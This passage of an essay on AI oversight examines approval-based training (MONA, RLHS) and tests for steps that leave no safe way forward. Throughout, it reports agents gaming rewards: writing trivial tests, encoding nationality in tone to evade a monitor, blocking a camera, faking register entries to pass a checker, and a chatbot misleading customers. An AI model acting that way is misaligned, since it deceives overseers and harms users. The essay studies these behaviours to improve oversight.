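A better display may raise an approver's confidence more than their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

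In both studies, however, the error was already in the finished work, and a good enough test could reveal it. An approver who asks whether a step leaves no safe way forward would have to take the step to test what follows.

None of these studies measures whether people can detect doomed prefixes. A study that did would need pairs of proposals with the same wording and the same immediate effect, only one of which leaves the winning region. For example, both proposals could be to revoke a key, with a spare available in only one case. The researchers would need a model small enough that they could compute its winning region, W. They would also have to record each decision before its consequences appeared and count refusals of harmless steps.

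Without such a study, we can't use the 13.6% from Anthropic's test as an estimate for doomed prefixes. People may do worse with these, which are harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command, or better if they know the system well and face only a few decisions.

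## Does using foresight make the approver a judge of outcomes?

An approver who applies the winning-region test refuses a step because of what she predicts might follow it. She makes that prediction before the agent acts, whereas someone judging outcomes would rely on what happened afterward. The difference matters most when the approver's verdicts also train the agent, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns approval. MONA, the Google DeepMind method in which an overseer scores each action for its expected usefulness, depends on keeping predictions separate from observed outcomes.

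### Ordinary and myopic training

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step t that maximises the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Training credits an early action with the later rewards it made possible. This is how a chess program learns to sacrifice a piece for a later advantage, and how an agent can learn a harmful plan whose first steps look safe.

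Myopic training maximises only rₜ, which amounts to setting γ to 0. An agent that learned only from immediate rewards would have little reason to prepare for later steps, so Farquhar and colleagues add a second term. Their agent maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the instantaneous reward for action a in state s. The term rᴬ is foresight approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Filan (2025), who interviewed David Lindner, one of the researchers, describes it as a person's sense of whether an action is generally good.

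In an invented example, an agent earns one point for each key it revokes. A checker reads the key register and blocks the agent from revoking a backup's last key. The agent can first correct a mistake in the register or enter a spare key that doesn't exist. The approver gives the correction 0.2 points. She gives the false entry none because she sees no use for it. With the false entry in place, the checker allows the agent to revoke the backup's last real key.

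| First step | Score for the first step | Points from the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the register | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Enter a false spare key | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary training with γ = 1 compares the totals and favours the false entry, while MONA compares only the first-step scores and favours the correction. The false entry is part of a multi-step reward hack, an undesired strategy whose high reward requires at least two steps together, none of which is enough alone. The entry earns no reward by itself, but the checker rejects the revocation without it.

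The approver doesn't need to recognise the false entry as an attack, as long as she sees no reason to reward it. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the aim is for agents to follow long-term strategies that humans can predict, without assuming that humans will notice bad behaviour.

Paul Christiano had proposed something similar in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a version of his text, starts from the worry that machines as smart as people might pursue their own objectives and shape the future to suit them. An approval-directed agent instead takes the action its overseer would rate most highly. The overseer only has to judge one action at a time, which is easier than defining in advance which futures are good. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method and tested it.

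### What the agent still has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's incentives with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. It has this incentive exactly when the diagram contains a path of arrows from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward that the agent maximises.

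In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state, and each state affects a reward that counts toward the agent's objective. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the current step's rewards count. The theorem is that the agent has a control incentive on the immediate state, the instantaneous reward and the approval score, but on nothing later.

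Because the approval score is one of these three variables, the agent still gains by making the approver believe that a step will turn out well, but not by using that step to raise the approval score of a later one.

The theorem covers only the incentives this training creates. An agent may already have bad habits from earlier training, and it may happen to take the first step of a hack because that step also looks good on its own. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA therefore can't guarantee the absence of multi-step reward hacking.

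### Tests, loans and a camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards trained earlier steps. Two of the environments had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024.

In the first, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code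 that sorted the list.

The ordinary agent earned more training reward, but the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setup was artificial in that the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

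The ordinary agent exceeded this limit without alerting the monitor. It had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change made almost no difference.

The monitor doesn't explain why the ordinary agent hid the nationality in the tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality increased the agent's reward, and the agent still used tone. They think that the model already tended not to mention nationality and that this tendency shaped what it tried during training.

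The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, after which the camera would end the episode. But it earned a point for every box it pushed in, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. The researchers computed the approval scores in advance, from each state's value under a policy that did the task as intended. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box. When trained with a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera.

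The researchers also added random noise to the approval scores. With noisier scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without the hack. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

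### When approval came from running the next step

An approver might try to improve her forecasts by running the next step and seeing what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, to decide on the loan. They then used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval score.

The agent being trained could not coordinate with its later self, because a different, frozen model made the decision. It still learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, which influenced the frozen model's decision. As before, changing the nationality changed the result, so multi-step reward hacking had returned even though the training was still myopic.

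This is the most informative result for the approver's position. The scores failed because they rewarded a summary for an effect that nobody had predicted or understood. An overseer asking whether the summary looked useful and neutral would have had no reason to reward a gloomy tone for English applicants. The evidence comes from only one two-step task with an older model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the details of loans, because any score that includes the actual result will also reward unwanted ways of producing it.

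### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to build approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at a score | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| She predicts how the step would help if she finished the task herself | It excludes good plans that she could not carry out |
| She predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on, without watching it | She may predict wrongly or the agent may mislead her |
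| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may reward a hack without telling her |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and she uses the result | It can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and she uses the final reward | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

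The main language-model experiments used the second method. The frozen decision-maker shows how the fourth can fail, because the summary influenced whoever made the decision. The third has a subtler problem. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it would succeed.

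The fifth method has some value because no simulator is complete, and the agent can't learn to exploit a feature of the real world that the simulator lacks.

### Where the winning-region test belongs

Farquhar and colleagues do not include the winning-region test on their list. They mention a similar idea, a safe envelope that an agent may not leave, but object that it is hard to construct in the real world, where there are usually many ways to cause any result. The following comparison is therefore an inference from the definitions.

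The test comes closest to the first method. The approver asks whether she could order a safe course after the step, so she relies on her own plan and doesn't need to know what the agent intends. If an algorithm computes the winning region for her, she also delegates to a stronger predictor, as in the third method. She then has to trust its model of the environment and its definition of harm.

The approver's verdict is about the future but doesn't depend on observing it. If she has the same information before a step in two runs, and events differ only afterwards, an approver who uses a model fixed beforehand must give the step the same verdict in both runs, while an outcome judge may give different ones.

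Forecasts also differ in how much they depend on the agent's later behaviour. The winning region depends on what some strategy could achieve, so the agent's own plans cannot bring a state into it. A guardrail that estimates risk_π(s), the probability of harm under the agent's usual behaviour π, may give a different verdict when π changes. If the guardrail makes this estimate by simulating the agent's next steps, it resembles the fifth method. Although the simulation finishes before the real step, approval of that step still depends on what the simulated agent does after it.

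Like the fourth method, a recovery-plan test runs a simulation. The plan is a fixed course of action, with no judgment that the agent can sway with a persuasive message. The agent can still benefit from an error in the simulator.

### A veto and a score

A verdict used as a veto removes an action from the agent's options, while the same verdict used as a score adds to the reward for taking it.

Suppose an agent can renew its backup early, delete temporary files or revoke its only key. The winning-region test accepts the first two actions and rejects the third. If the test is used as a veto, the agent can't revoke the key and chooses between the other two actions by task reward. If the test is used as a score, with 1 for accepted actions and 0 for rejected ones, it adds the same amount to both safe actions, so it doesn't help the agent choose the useful one. If revoking the key earned a task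 reward of 5 and deleting files earned 2, the totals would be 5 and 3, and the agent would learn to revoke the key.

An approver can therefore use the winning-region test as a veto and foresight approval as a separate score for usefulness. If A(s) is the set of actions that pass the test in state s, the agent would choose

the action a in A(s) with the highest rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

MONA's experiments did not test this combination. In principle, the veto would stop a high usefulness score from outweighing a doomed future, and the score would account for usefulness, which the test does not measure.

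A veto creates less pressure to mislead the approver than a detailed score does. An agent rewarded for every extra point of approval gains by making an acceptable step look even better, but under a veto it gains nothing by making a step look better than it needs to pass. If a useful step is likely to fail the test, though, training can still favour agents that make it look safe. The difference between vetoes and scores also disappears if each refusal reduces the agent's reward, or if a company later trains its agents on records of approved and refused steps, because the vetoes then act as scores.

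### Useful approval already tracks consequences

Richard Ngo argued in 2020, in a critique that Farquhar and colleagues cite, that myopic training has little to offer because useful approval must already take consequences into account. If an agent is to do well on a long task, somebody has to work out which actions help in the long run. In his view, the supervisor must predict an action's results and rate them, so she might as well wait and rate the actual results.

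Waiting has a clear advantage when results are hard to predict. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary supervisor can give no reward at first and then a high or low one when the reply arrives. A foresight approver has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

Two of Farquhar and colleagues' own proofs support part of this argument, because in both, good approval is a prediction of consequences. They first prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval for each action equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy, so the ideal approver forecasts rewards perfectly. They also prove that an agent does at least as well as an expert if its approval scores come from the expert's value function.

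Ngo's critique also rests on an equivalence. If M(s, a) is the approval for an action and s′ is the state that follows, one can define a reward

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · (the highest M available in s′)

An agent that maximises the discounted total of r over the whole run has the same best policy as an agent that maximises M one step at a time. So the choice between long and short horizons seems to make no difference.

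The equivalence holds because the second term cancels the benefit of reaching a state where approval is high. If a step will let the agent get an inflated score later, the formula subtracts that score in advance. Adding up the approvals over a run makes no such correction, so the agent would gain from a false register entry when it led to an approved revocation. The reward r also uses the approver's predictions M. If she replaced them with what she saw happen, she would change both the information behind the verdict and the training horizon.

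Ngo is right that foresight approval concerns consequences, but using foresight does not make the approver a judge of outcomes. She gives credit only for consequences she foresees, whereas a judge of outcomes can reward a result however it came about, including through a hack or luck. As a result, the approver can't reward a brilliant step that she doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move.

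This drawback is smaller for a safety veto. To allow a step, the approver has to foresee only one safe course after it, not the step's full value. She could allow a strange move in a board game because nothing harmful can follow, even if she did not know why the agent chose it. She would still refuse some safe steps because she could not foresee a safe course after them.

Ngo also pointed out that an agent with myopic training may still think far ahead. Training on approval for useful long-term plans may require it to. Myopic training removes a reward for multi-step hacks, but it can't ensure that the agent has no long-term aims of its own.

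### When foresight rewards misleading the approver

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence against foresight. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. A person who rates advice before acting on it is predicting how it will turn out, and the model can influence that prediction.

In one of their tasks, a chatbot advises a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer can't. The researchers define two values for the advice, which in simplified form are

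foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) · U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world and U(s) is how well the customer will do in it. The customer assigns probability b(s) to s after the conversation, while w(s) comes from a separate world model that doesn't use the chatbot's answer.

Suppose buying the television is worth 1 if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. It doesn't, but the chatbot convinces the customer that there is a 90% chance it does. The foresight value of the purchase is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the hindsight value is −1, so training on the foresight value rewards the chatbot for lying.

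Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates the customer's decision and its outcome before an evaluator gives a rating. A larger language model simulated the evaluators during training. The researchers then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 when they decided whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

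| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. People were about equally pleased with both chatbots at first, so their immediate ratings did not show that one was much worse.

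MONA's theorem leaves this incentive in place, since the agent can still gain by influencing the source of its approval. Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a rater in a single answer is a single-step hack, which MONA does not address. They expect hindsight feedback to encourage multi-step hacks, as in the loan experiment. They prefer to keep foresight feedback and use other methods to help overseers judge single steps.

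The two studies reach different recommendations partly because their measures of success differ. In the shop, the outcome was a good measure of what the customer wanted, but her prediction was unreliable. The outcome measure in the loan task was flawed because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. Hindsight helps when results are harder to manipulate than beliefs, but does harm when the agent can get good results in unwanted ways.

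Hindsight is also weak for judging doomed prefixes because the harm may come late or never. If the approver simulated one drive and the road was dry, holding speed near the cliff would look fine. Simulating every outcome the model allows would avoid this, but the approver would then be applying the winning-region test rather than judging by one result.

The approver can learn from Liang and colleagues not to rely only on the agent for her facts. The world model helped because the chatbot had no influence over it. Similarly, if she checks for spare keys in a system the agent cannot write to, the agent's assurances cannot change what she finds. She still has to predict what may happen next, and she may predict poorly even when her facts are right.

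### Learning from incidents

Part of an approver's model of the environment will come from past accidents. Suppose she approves revoking a key, the backup expires, and she learns that nobody can reissue the key. She then refuses similar revocations. An outcome has changed her verdicts, so over many incidents she might seem to become a slow judge of outcomes.

An outcome judge would give the agent a bad score for that revocation. The approver instead uses the outcome to correct her model, then applies the corrected model to later steps, including those that would have ended well by luck. She still judges each step by the model she had before that step. If she went back and rescored the old step for training, she would be judging by outcome, even if she called it an update.

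Learning from good outcomes is riskier for the approver than learning from accidents. An accident proves that an event is possible, so she is right to add it to her model, but a series of harmless runs can't prove that it is impossible. If she relaxes her rules after such a series, she may be treating a doomed prefix as safe because no accident happened to follow it.

Repeated corrections can also favour harm that nobody notices. Each time people find a bad strategy and block it, further training may strengthen another that they miss. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

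The length of the training horizon also matters. If an action is credited with rewards that come after the approver's corrections, an agent can gain by hiding an incident that would have made her stricter. MONA removes this incentive because an action gets no credit for its effect on her later scores. Outcomes still slowly influence her model, though, so there is still a risk that she learns only from the failures she can see.

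### Training under a fixed shield

Replacing the approver with a fixed shield removes the risk of persuasion, but full-horizon training can still steer the agent towards errors in the shield's model. The agent maximises its total reward over all the action sequences the shield allows. If the model is right, they are all safe. If an error in the model lets the agent take a dooming step that leads to more reward, training will strengthen the earlier actions that lead to that step.

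The agent can get around a shield without knowing that it exists, by trying many sequences and repeating those that earn more. For example, after a learned Blocker closed off the *Road Runner* agent's usual way of dying for points, the agent found another way that the Blocker didn't detect.

In the key-register example, the checker behaves like a shield whose model treats every key in the register as real. Under that model, entering a false key and revoking one of two listed keys are both harmless. The shield therefore allows both steps, and the backup loses its only real key. Ordinary training teaches the agent to make the false entry because the revocation earns a point later. In the theorem's terms, the state the shield reads is one of the later states an ordinary agent has an incentive to control.

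Myopic training removes the agent's reason to set up the error in advance. The agent is now rewarded for making a false entry only if the approver approves that entry itself, and the approver sees no use for it. But if an old mistake has already left a false key in the register, a myopic agent can learn to revoke the real one, because doing so earns a point immediately. The approver has to catch such single-step errors by checking the facts, or somebody has to correct the shield.

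A horizon between one step and the whole run gives only partial protection. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a version of the camera environment where the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the view. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before training produced the hack. A designer who knew the length of the shortest hack could therefore allow a longer horizon, but if the model has an unknown error, she has to guess that length.

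Very long steps cause the same difficulty. If an agent could write the false entry and revoke the key in a single script, it would receive one score for both, and myopic training would no longer separate them. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. For an approver, this means she must be able to work out how a step would affect the remaining safe courses before she allows it.
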